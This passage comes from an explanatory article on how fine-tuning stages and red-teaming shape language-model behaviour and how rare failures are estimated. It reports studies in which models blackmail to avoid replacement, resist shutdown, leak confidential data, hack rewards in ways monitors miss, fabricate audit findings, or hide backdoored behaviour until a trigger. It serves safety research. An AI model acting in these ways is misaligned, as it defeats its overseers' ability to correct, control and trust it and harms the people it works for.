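The researchers attribute the generally smaller shifts to the preference data, in which preferred and rejected answers seldom took different stances and differed mostly in style, including verbosity. To test this, they generated supporting and opposing answers to 9,453 prompts and consistently marked one side as preferred. When supporting answers were preferred, DPO raised Llama-3-3B's probability of supporting immigration by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. PPO barely changed it, whichever side was preferred, probably because the KL penalty kept the model close to its SFT version. With a weaker penalty, PPO moved the model further.

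So later stages can determine how a model balances a trade-off, but mainly when the answers being compared differ on it. This would also explain why similar preference data could change answer length so much in earlier studies. Otherwise, the balance from SFT tends to remain, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini behaved much the same on safety tests with and without the later stages. However, Bhatia and colleagues' models had at most eight billion parameters and went through far less RL than current production models.

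### Leaving the choice until use

Developers don't have to fix one balance for everybody. One way to avoid it uses only SFT. It adds a label to each demonstration, such as "short" or "thorough", and trains the model to predict the answer from the prompt and the label:

$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x, a)$$

where $a$ is the label. Jiang and colleagues class such methods as preference-conditioned fine-tuning. With a 60/40 split between the two answers about bleach, the lowest possible loss without labels is 0.67 nats. With labels it is zero, because the label determines which of the two answers comes next. The user can then choose by supplying the label.

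A program can generate length labels by counting words, so they add no human judgment or other information that wasn't already in the answer. They let users ask for short answers, but the data still doesn't show which length readers prefer. Labels for helpfulness or correctness do add information, because somebody has to judge the answer. A low rating gives SFT a negative signal, as do the prefixes that mark wrong solutions.

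Labels can also bring along other qualities. By Bayes' rule, the ideal model satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x, a) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, y)}{P(a \mid x)}$$

so asking for a short answer gives a sample of the demonstrators' short answers, including whatever else those had in common. If demonstrators in a hurry wrote most of them, users who ask for brevity will get hurried answers. This is the same kind of problem as the length penalty that made a model overconfident, and developers can reduce it by having the same careful writers produce both versions.

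Another way is to train one model for each goal and combine them later. Suppose model A has been trained with reward $r_A$ and model B with $r_B$, using the same starting model and the same KL penalty. If both reach the penalised optimum, each is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$ for its own reward, and so

$$\pi_A^{\,w}\,\pi_B^{\,1-w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{\,(w r_A + (1-w) r_B)/\beta}$$

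The right-hand side is the optimum for a weighted sum of the two rewards, so users can change the weight $w$ without any new training. If model A gives the short answer about bleach 90% of the time and model B gives it 20% of the time, the combination gives it 60% of the time with equal weights and 81% with a weight of 0.8 on model A. The formula applies to whole answers. Combining the two models' probabilities one token at a time only approximates it and requires running both models. In 2023 Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups, an approximation that needs less computation because it averages the parameters of the separately trained models into a single model.

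Users of current chatbots mostly choose the answer length in the prompt or through a setting. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a setting for low, medium or high verbosity. A single sentence in the prompt can also have a large effect, as the concise and detailed versions of GPT-4 in Dubois and colleagues' test show. For reasoning models, the software can also control the length directly while the model writes, a technique called budget forcing.

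Developers can also write down the balance they want. OpenAI publishes a specification of how its models should behave. During the GPT-4o episode, it also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce much of the harm before the rollback was complete. But the specification already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the update. It had no effect on sycophancy because the rewards favoured that behaviour and no test before release checked for it.

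## How rare failures are measured and reached by training

GPT-4o's flattery was common enough that a simple test for sycophancy would probably have caught it before release. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers is much harder to catch. Developers need to find examples of it before they can train against it directly or check whether training has made it rarer.

### Rare prompts and rare answers

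Some failures are rare because few people send the prompt that causes them. A chatbot might correctly answer ordinary questions about mixing bleach but approve of a dangerous mixture when asked in rhyme. Others are rare because they depend on chance, as when one in 10,000 people who ask the ordinary question gets the dangerous answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety tests try many prompts but draw only one or a few answers to each, so they easily miss failures that depend on chance.

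Demonstrations are unlikely to include the rhyming question. If one prompt in 10,000 is of this type, a dataset the size of InstructGPT's, with 13,000 prompts, has a 27% chance of containing none. At one in a million, the chance is 99%. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) links such failures to the way training averages the loss over many examples, which lets a model do very badly on a few unusual inputs. But once someone notices the problem, it is easy to train on, because the model fails on these prompts nearly every time and SFT pushes hard against a wrong answer that the model is likely to give.

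For the ordinary question, the dataset may contain hundreds of correct answers about bleach and still do little to suppress a rare bad one, because training pushes less against a bad answer when that answer is less likely. The demonstrators also have no reason to write more correct answers, because every answer they see from the model looks fine.

In practice the two causes overlap. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original request and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings.

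### What a clean test shows

If a failure has probability $p$, then $n$ independent answers contain no failure with probability

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If each answer fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ answers falls to about 5% when $np = \ln 20 \approx 3$. So after $n$ answers without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$.

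| Answers tested, no failures | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Highest plausible rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 97% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0.01% |

A model with this failure would pass a test of 1,000 answers nine times out of ten, but would give about 100,000 bad answers over a billion queries that could trigger it. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about behaviour that developers never observe before release. The 30,000 answers in the last row equal the number of demonstrations needed under log loss for twenty-to-one evidence against the same failure, because both are calculated from the probability of $n$ good answers in a row.

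Measuring a rate takes even more answers than putting a ceiling on it. Ten failures in 10,000 answers are compatible with any rate from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To reduce the standard error to a tenth of the rate, a developer needs about 100 failures, which takes about a million answers if one in 10,000 fails.

Angell and colleagues ran a test of this size on five open models, using 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT collection. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. For each request, they first generated one answer by having the model always choose its most probable next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers.

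| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

All five models had gone through preference training after SFT, so the later stage had left these failures in place too.

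An AI judge decided which answers were harmful, and even a very reliable judge makes mistakes across 10,000 answers per request. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model were perfectly safe. The Olmo-3-7B result suggests that the judge did better than that. If every flag for that model was a mistake, the judge was wrong about once in 50,000 answers, and at that rate mistakes would produce a flagged answer for 18% of requests, not 74%. Most of the failures in the Llama and Qwen rows are therefore probably real, unless the judge does much worse on those models' answers.

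### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Developers can't test a billion prompts before release, but they may be able to extrapolate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a prompt which has so far produced only good answers still has some probability $p$ of producing a bad one. They compute this probability for every prompt in a small test set and turn it into a score,

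$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

which rises with $p$. Then they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set. The theory of extreme values, a branch of statistics, predicts that the line will be roughly straight under fairly general conditions.

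A straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\log p$ for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst of 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is $10^{-2.67}$, or about one in 460, and for the worst of 100,000 it is $10^{-1.78}$, or about one in 60.

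Jones and colleagues tested this with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a model wrote 100,000 prompts meant to extract instructions, and the researchers forecast the results for up to 90,000 prompts from as few as 100. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed sentence per substance. For chlorine gas, the sentence was that it can be made by mixing bleach and vinegar. A safe answer to the bathroom question would mention the same fact, so the wording of an answer is not always enough to tell whether it is harmful.

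They compared the forecasts with those from a simpler method, which fits a normal curve to all the scores. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen failure probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
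| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten. The line's forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

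The chance of at least one failure combines all the prompts:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

It can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. With 100,000 prompts that each fail once in 100,000 tries, it is 63%.

Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole answers and counting those that contained a key term. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17, though these failures were common enough to appear within 500 answers. All their tests assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the developers tested. An attacker who changes tactics after seeing a refusal would break that assumption. The forecasts also covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test set, far short of the step from a few thousand prompts to a billion.

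### Sampling from a model made worse on purpose

The forecasts need each prompt's failure probability, which is expensive to measure when failures depend on chance. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw answers from an unsafe version of the model, which fails often, and then correct for the difference:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

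Here $\pi$ is the real model, $q$ is the unsafe version, $y_1$ to $y_k$ are the sampled answers, and $h$ is one for a harmful answer and zero otherwise. Suppose the real model gives the dangerous answer about bleach one time in 10,000 and the unsafe version gives it one time in five. Each dangerous answer then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. If we take 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 are dangerous, and the estimate is $100/2{,}000/500$, or one in 10,000. If we took the 500 samples from the real model instead, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

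The procedure has four steps:

1. Average the model's internal activations over unsafe examples and over safe ones, and take the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely.
2. Keep the unsafe version close to the real model, either by mixing the two models' token probabilities or by letting the real model take over after the first few tokens.
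3. Use a tenth of the prompts to choose the settings that should give the least noisy estimates.
4. Sample answers to every prompt from the chosen version, have a judge mark the harmful ones, and apply the formula.

On the StrongREJECT requests, Angell and colleagues' estimates from 1,000 samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their tests, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. They then used the method to estimate the probabilities that forecasting requires. From 30% of the reworded requests, they could predict fairly well how bad the worst of the other 70% would be.

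Their smallest estimates are less certain. For one request, they put Phi-4's failure probability at five in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, and they tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

Importance sampling can go wrong if the unsafe version fails in fewer ways than the real model. Suppose the real model sometimes begins the dangerous answer with "Yes" and sometimes with "Sure", but the unsafe version almost always begins it with "Yes". Most estimates will then miss the "Sure" answers and be too low, but occasionally a "Sure" answer will be sampled and given an enormous weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail and pull it back towards the original when a few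 samples start to dominate the estimate. Unlike Angell and colleagues, they don't need starting examples of the failure, but they do need a score that indicates when the copy is getting closer to failing.

Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in ten million, even with the training of the copy included. The estimates could be off by a factor of about 16. The events, such as particular tokens appearing in the output, were also simpler than most safety failures, and the larger of the two models had only 2.6 billion parameters.

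*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* estimates the probability of a rare event through a series of score levels instead of searching for the event directly. If one in ten samples reaches the first of eight levels, and one in ten of the samples at each level reaches the next, the final event has a probability of $10^{-8}$, but each step only involves an event with a probability of one in ten.

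### Why RL slows down on rare failures

RL can penalise a mistake directly only if the model makes it during training. InstructGPT's RL step used 31,000 prompts. If 1% of them had been about household chemicals, and the model had failed in one of every 10,000 answers to such prompts, it would have had only about a 3% chance of producing a failure when answering each prompt once.

We can work out how quickly RL removes a failure in the simplified setting where every answer has its own logit. If the failure scores one point less than the other answers, each step of size 1 lowers its probability by about $c\,p^2$, where $c$ is between 1 and 2 and is largest when one good answer dominates. After $t$ steps,

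$$\frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p_0} + c\,t$$

With $c = 1$, the failure rate takes 900 steps to fall from 1% to 0.1%, another 9,000 to reach 0.01%, and another 90,000 to reach 0.001%. SFT follows the same curve if the good answers appear in its demonstrations in the same proportions as the model already produces them.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, saw a similar slowdown in a real but tiny model. They trained DistilGPT2 to continue the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, which let them compute the exact probability of an offensive continuation. Two standard RL methods reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all.

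Zhao and colleagues' own method, RePULSe, looks for bad answers deliberately. It trains a second model to sample from

$$\sigma(y) \propto \pi(y)\,e^{-\lambda r(y)}$$

which favours answers with a low reward $r$ that the main model might still give. Training then lowers the main model's probability of those answers, alongside ordinary RL. If the failure has a probability of one in 10,000 and scores one point less than everything else, $\lambda = 9.2$ makes it half of the samples from $\sigma$. The push against it then no longer depends on waiting for the main model to fail.

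In the DistilGPT2 experiment, RePULSe brought the probability of offensive continuations much lower than standard RL did, with almost the same average reward. It made half as many updates to the main model, because the researchers gave every method the same total number of samples. They also report a better balance between average reward and bad outputs in further experiments. A later training stage can therefore reach rare failures, but only by searching for them.

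Zhao and colleagues note that when RL penalises a bad answer, it can also lower the probability of similar bad answers it never samples. The curve above does not include this effect.

### Traits that RL makes more common

RL can also make a rare behaviour more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. The researchers tested it on several RL pipelines. They want measurements to replace the mostly qualitative arguments about why misaligned traits spread, and to help developers remove the cause. Flattery, for example, might spread because a grader rewards it directly, or because flattering answers tend to be longer and the grader rewards length. Developers would have to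 change the reward differently in each case.

The simplest pressure toward a trait is to reward it directly. If answers with the trait score one point *more* than others, the sign in the formula above changes and $1/p$ falls by $c$ per step. Starting from one in 10,000 with $c = 1$, the trait takes 9,000 steps to reach 0.1%, then only 900 more to reach 1% and about 90 more to reach 10%. Halfway through training, the trait would appear in one answer in 5,000, so a test might well miss it.

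A trait that SFT has left at one in 100,000 therefore takes ten times as long to spread as one at one in 10,000. The research group Geodesic illustrates such "rich-get-richer" dynamics in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which examines how a model's state before RL affects the outcome. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly argues that the reward function can evaluate only what a model tries during RL.

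A low starting rate may not be enough protection, though. In another toy model, *Physics of RL* found that reasoning aimed at getting reward for its own sake could dominate after training, however rare it was at the start, if the RL tasks were diverse enough. These toy models don't establish the actual rates in a production system.

### Making a failure common enough to train on

Red-teaming means trying to provoke failures. People can write the prompts, or a model can generate thousands of them, as in Jones and colleagues' tests. An attacking model can revise a prompt repeatedly until it works, and a search program can use the target model's gradients to find odd strings of text that make the model comply.

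The xenophobia request shows how much this can help. Suppose RL samples a group of 16 answers to each prompt. With the original wording, Phi-4 would give a harmful answer in about one of every 67,000 groups. With the worst rewording, an average of about three answers per group would be harmful, so RL would have a harmful answer to penalise in almost every group.

Developers can use the prompt just as well for SFT by writing a good answer to it. At a failure probability of 19%, SFT pushes the failure's probability down harder than a DPO pair at the default setting, so DPO loses the advantage it has on rare failures.

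Yang and colleagues point out that finding such a prompt doesn't show how often users will run into the failure. Jones and colleagues add that an optimiser may find failures too rare to occur in practice while missing more likely ones. Their forecasts can help decide where to search. Using the forecasts to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one led to the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100.

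Models can also learn to do the searching. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate models whose instructions contained planted hidden behaviours. Under their first reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations worked more reliably, and including models with nothing planted kept false alarms rare. The trained auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. However, they also cite a benchmark on which production auditing systems largely failed against models hardened to resist them, so a search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviours.

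### Whether the fix carries over

Red-teaming finds only some of the prompts that cause a failure, so its value depends on how training on those prompts changes the model's responses to the rest. The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2026 study in which OpenAI used RL to strengthen traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. OpenAI trained the model on realistic conversations about health, science, education and other subjects, each designed to test a trait under pressure, ambiguity or competing incentives. The resulting model outperformed a compute-matched baseline on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks.

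Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with public data and open models. On GPT-OSS-20B, the improvement carried over to subjects outside the training data and to other alignment benchmarks, and the model was also more resistant to prompts telling it to adopt a harmful persona. The effect was much weaker on two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

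Both studies measured average scores, which can improve even if a failure still occurs one time in 10,000. Zhao and colleagues' result is more relevant to rare failures because RePULSe trained models directly against unlikely bad outputs and also made them more resistant to adversarial prompts than standard RL did.

Fixes can also generalise badly. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that if developers penalise cheating that a monitor detects during RL, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. They instead let the model learn from the detected cases, but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models with simple monitors, this could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed. Removing bad examples from SFT data often works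 poorly too, according to *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026). When researchers deliberately trained models to hide a bad behaviour until a particular trigger appeared, the behaviour survived several kinds of safety training.

To check a fix, developers need variants of the prompt that they did not use in training. If the model answers 300 such rewordings of the bleach question once each and gives no dangerous answer, its failure rate on rewordings of this kind is probably below 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, developers would need 30,000 safe answers or an estimator like that of Angell and colleagues. To use the estimator, they would also have to build a new unsafe version of the model, because training has changed the model.

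## What studies of production models show

Most experiments described so far used small open models. A developer of a production model can test the claim about SFT more directly by skipping the later training stages and comparing the resulting model with the one it released.

### Gemini without the later stages

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, from June 2026, reports such a comparison. The researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and applied only SFT, using Gemini's own SFT data. They then ran these models and the production versions on the same tests:

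- ODCV, a benchmark in which an agent with software tools faces a conflict between ethics and pressure to perform
- single-prompt moral dilemmas, scored for how often the model chose wrongly and how often it seemed to know it was in a test
- harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, scored for unsafe answers and over-refusal
- a programming task with a chance to cheat, in which the model had to optimise an algorithm against a timing script it was not allowed to edit
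- 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio, with the model's reasoning and answers checked for several unwanted behaviours

The two versions of each model scored about the same across the tests, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour comes from pretraining and SFT together, and they plan to intervene at the SFT stage. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list the study as part of an effort to change production Gemini models.

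The similar scores of the SFT-only and production models are the strongest evidence against a simple reading of the claim. If SFT on good answers taught a model nothing about how to avoid bad ones, the later stages should have made a visible difference. But both sets of scores may still be poor. The SFT-only models had the same faults as the production models to about the same degree in these tests, so the later stages hadn't removed them.

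Google DeepMind warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. One reader of the post suggested that Gemini's safety RL may be weak, in which case the comparison shows little about what RL can do. Another asked how the models score after pretraining alone, since that score is needed to separate the effect of pretraining from that of SFT.

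A later study by the same team traces some of Gemini's traits to the model that wrote its SFT answers. If that model had been trained with RL, it could have learned from penalties on bad answers, and Gemini could then have learned the resulting behavior from its good answers.

The tests also can't show much about rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers would turn up about five times in answers to the 50,000 user prompts. The researchers say many of the cases their automated judge flagged are probably mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged only one answer in 1,000, it would produce 50 false alarms, and an SFT-only model with five real failures would look the same as a production model with none.

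### Deleting examples and replacing answers

If SFT data causes a bad behaviour, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In the later study, Engels and Nanda at Google DeepMind looked into why this often fails. They examined three traits of Gemini after SFT:

- **Date confusion:** the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The test asks it to summarise documents dated 2026.
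- **Blackmail:** in a contrived scenario, the model works as a company's email agent, learns that it faces replacement, and can use a secret it has found to prevent this.
- **Negative emotion:** the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The researchers chose 10,000 prompts at random from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits. For each prompt, they used the original answer, written by QwQ-32B or DeepSeek R1, and new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set of answers, so that only the answers differed between runs.

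With Gemini's answers, the student showed date confusion and blackmail. With Olmo's answers it did not. Next, Engels and Nanda looked for the prompts responsible. They picked out the 734 where Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and the 540 where either answer involved roleplay. They then mixed the two sets of answers in different ways. The pattern was the same for date confusion with the date prompts and for blackmail with the roleplay prompts:

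| Answers to the chosen prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the student show the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes, almost as before |

Deleting 5–7% of the data had almost no effect, while replacing the answers to the same prompts removed the behaviour. After deletion, the student probably still generalises from more than 9,000 other Gemini answers when a prompt mentions a date. After replacement, it also has 734 examples of treating dates normally, which likely explains the difference.

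The swap design also weakens several explanations for why filtering fails:

- Pretraining can't have fixed the two traits for good, because the same pretrained model lost them when the answers changed.
- The prompts alone can't be responsible, because they stayed the same.
- Subliminal learning, in which a teacher passes on traits through unrelated data, is unlikely. It usually requires a teacher and student with the same initial parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different ones.
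- The student probably didn't just learn that it was Gemini and adopt the whole character, because the three traits responded differently. Negative emotion fell when the prompts changed and hardly depended on which model had written the answers.

Two explanations remain. The other answers may contain traces of the trait too mild for a filter to catch, or the student may infer from them what kind of assistant would write this way and adopt that assistant's other traits. Engels and Nanda think that Gemini blackmails because it tends to roleplay, and that the student picks up this tendency.

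The researchers call their results preliminary, and they found the relevant prompts by guessing. Nearly every subset they tried had some effect on blackmail. Using Gemini's answers to just 89 safety prompts, under 1% of the data, made blackmail more common. Developers who don't know which prompts matter may therefore have to replace many more answers than this experiment suggests.

Still, the swap removed two bad behaviours using plain SFT, without any rejected responses. But it required another model that could answer the same prompts without the unwanted trait.

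### Traits that survive filtering and rewriting

Filtering has also failed with agents. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic records of an agent using software tools. In some records the agent did harm, for instance by shutting down another agent's process. Dixit then had a model remove the harmful steps, and separately generated harmless records from scratch. The table gives the share of test runs in which the fine-tuned model leaked confidential information.

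| Training records | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| With harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same, harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| ToolACE, a public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Even harmless records made leaks more common, so some of the increase comes from fine-tuning itself. The extra nine points in the filtered version suggest that the instruction to write harmful records also affected the steps that looked innocent. Dixit used one model and one version of the test prompt, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

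A filter may also remove almost nothing. In one experiment in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), an AI auditor checked 1,200 records that had already passed a keyword filter and rejected one. The student's average rate of unsafe behaviour was 41.8% after the audit, compared with 35.5% before. The increase is probably noise, since results varied widely between training runs, but there was no sign of a decrease.

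Rewording the teacher's answers isn't enough to stop its preferences from passing to the student either. *Imprinting* (2026) trained students on correct answers from teachers that differed in how strongly they avoided harm. Students of the harm-avoiding teacher stayed more harm-avoidant than students of the harm-accepting one, even after a different model had paraphrased all the answers. In Engels and Nanda's experiment, the other model answered each prompt from scratch, which may be why replacing the original answers worked.

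People also find it hard to spot risky data by reading it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small SFT datasets, built by automated search, that look ordinary but cause behaviours such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who were shown a sample of these datasets predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for an AI model. The search was designed to find such datasets, so the number it found doesn't show how often they arise by accident.

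Ye and colleagues note that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business-skills data and later found that the data had increased dishonesty. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8*, the next model was more honest but did somewhat worse in adversarial situations, probably because Anthropic had left out this kind of training. Removing the data may have improved honesty because Anthropic dropped the whole component rather than only the visibly dishonest examples. The new model probably differed in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment.

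### Answers that include the reasons

The content of good answers also matters. Anthropic studied this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in the email-agent scenario. For *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) had Claude generate thousands of similar situations, in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the model did not act unethically. They then measured how often it misbehaved in three test scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

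This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the tests. One reason may be that the answers were ordinary samples from a model, with only the failures filtered out. If the model also failed on 22% of the training situations, the KL divergence of the filtered answers from its original answers was only $-\log 0.78$, or about 0.25 nats.

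The researchers then generated new answers using a prompt with added instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training. In the new answers, the model acted as it had before but explained its ethical reasons more often. After training on the best version, the model misbehaved about 3% of the time.

| SFT data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
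|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting temptation, with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

In the last dataset, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight. The AI gives thoughtful advice and faces no temptation itself. Kutasov and colleagues describe this set as 28 times as efficient, based on comparing its 3 million tokens with the 85 million of the larger temptation set. It is about a tenth the size of the 29-million-token version and gave a somewhat better result.

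The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. For the final dataset, Claude reviewed each answer against the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and then rewrote the answer. Without this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no extra training. No run in the table used rejected responses, but the rewritten answers reflected a judgment about the weaknesses of the first drafts, much as corrected mistakes did in the experiments on adding wrong answers.

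More than the reasons probably changed, since instructions and rewriting can also affect an answer's length, tone and attention to detail. Kutasov and colleagues did rule out the number of examples as an explanation by cutting several of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each and getting similar results.

A low rate of misbehaviour on the test scenarios can be a misleading guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on the artificial temptations, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best in a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour.

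Kutasov and colleagues think the blackmail came mostly from a gap in the training data. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, so in an unfamiliar agent scenario the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, no fine-tuning example taught the model to blackmail.

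### Explanations before demonstrations

One way to fill such gaps is to train on documents that explain the intended behaviour. Before SFT, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits lasted through later RL on harmlessness. The researchers stress that such documents don't replace good RL. If RL rewards cheating, they don't expect the documents to prevent it.

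In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show why explanations help. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents. One set attributed a liking for certain cheeses to their low price, and the other to their connection with American culture. Both copies then went through SFT on the same stated preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

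The statements about cheese fit both motives equally well, so SFT on them couldn't determine which motive the model would apply elsewhere. The short answers about bleach were ambiguous in the same way.

Li and colleagues then trained models on documents that explained why an AI should accept its own replacement, followed by SFT on simple conversations. They measured how often the models took harmful actions as email agents facing replacement.

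| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on conversations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then SFT on conversations | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the SFT alone came close to this result. But when the researchers increased the SFT data to as many as 80,000 conversations with written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Explanations therefore reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs, by a factor of about ten in this case, but enough good demonstrations can achieve the same result on this test.

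Not every kind of document works. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026), OpenAI trained a model similar to its o4-mini on 230,000 fictional accounts of AIs choosing the right action, then gave it SFT and RL on math, coding and other reasoning tasks. Compared with a model that wasn't trained on the accounts, it did slightly better on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents, but no better when it acted as an agent. On most chat tests, a version trained on accounts of AIs *misbehaving* scored about as well. OpenAI included no safety demonstrations after the documents, which could explain why its result differed from Li and colleagues'.

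### Rejected responses in a production model

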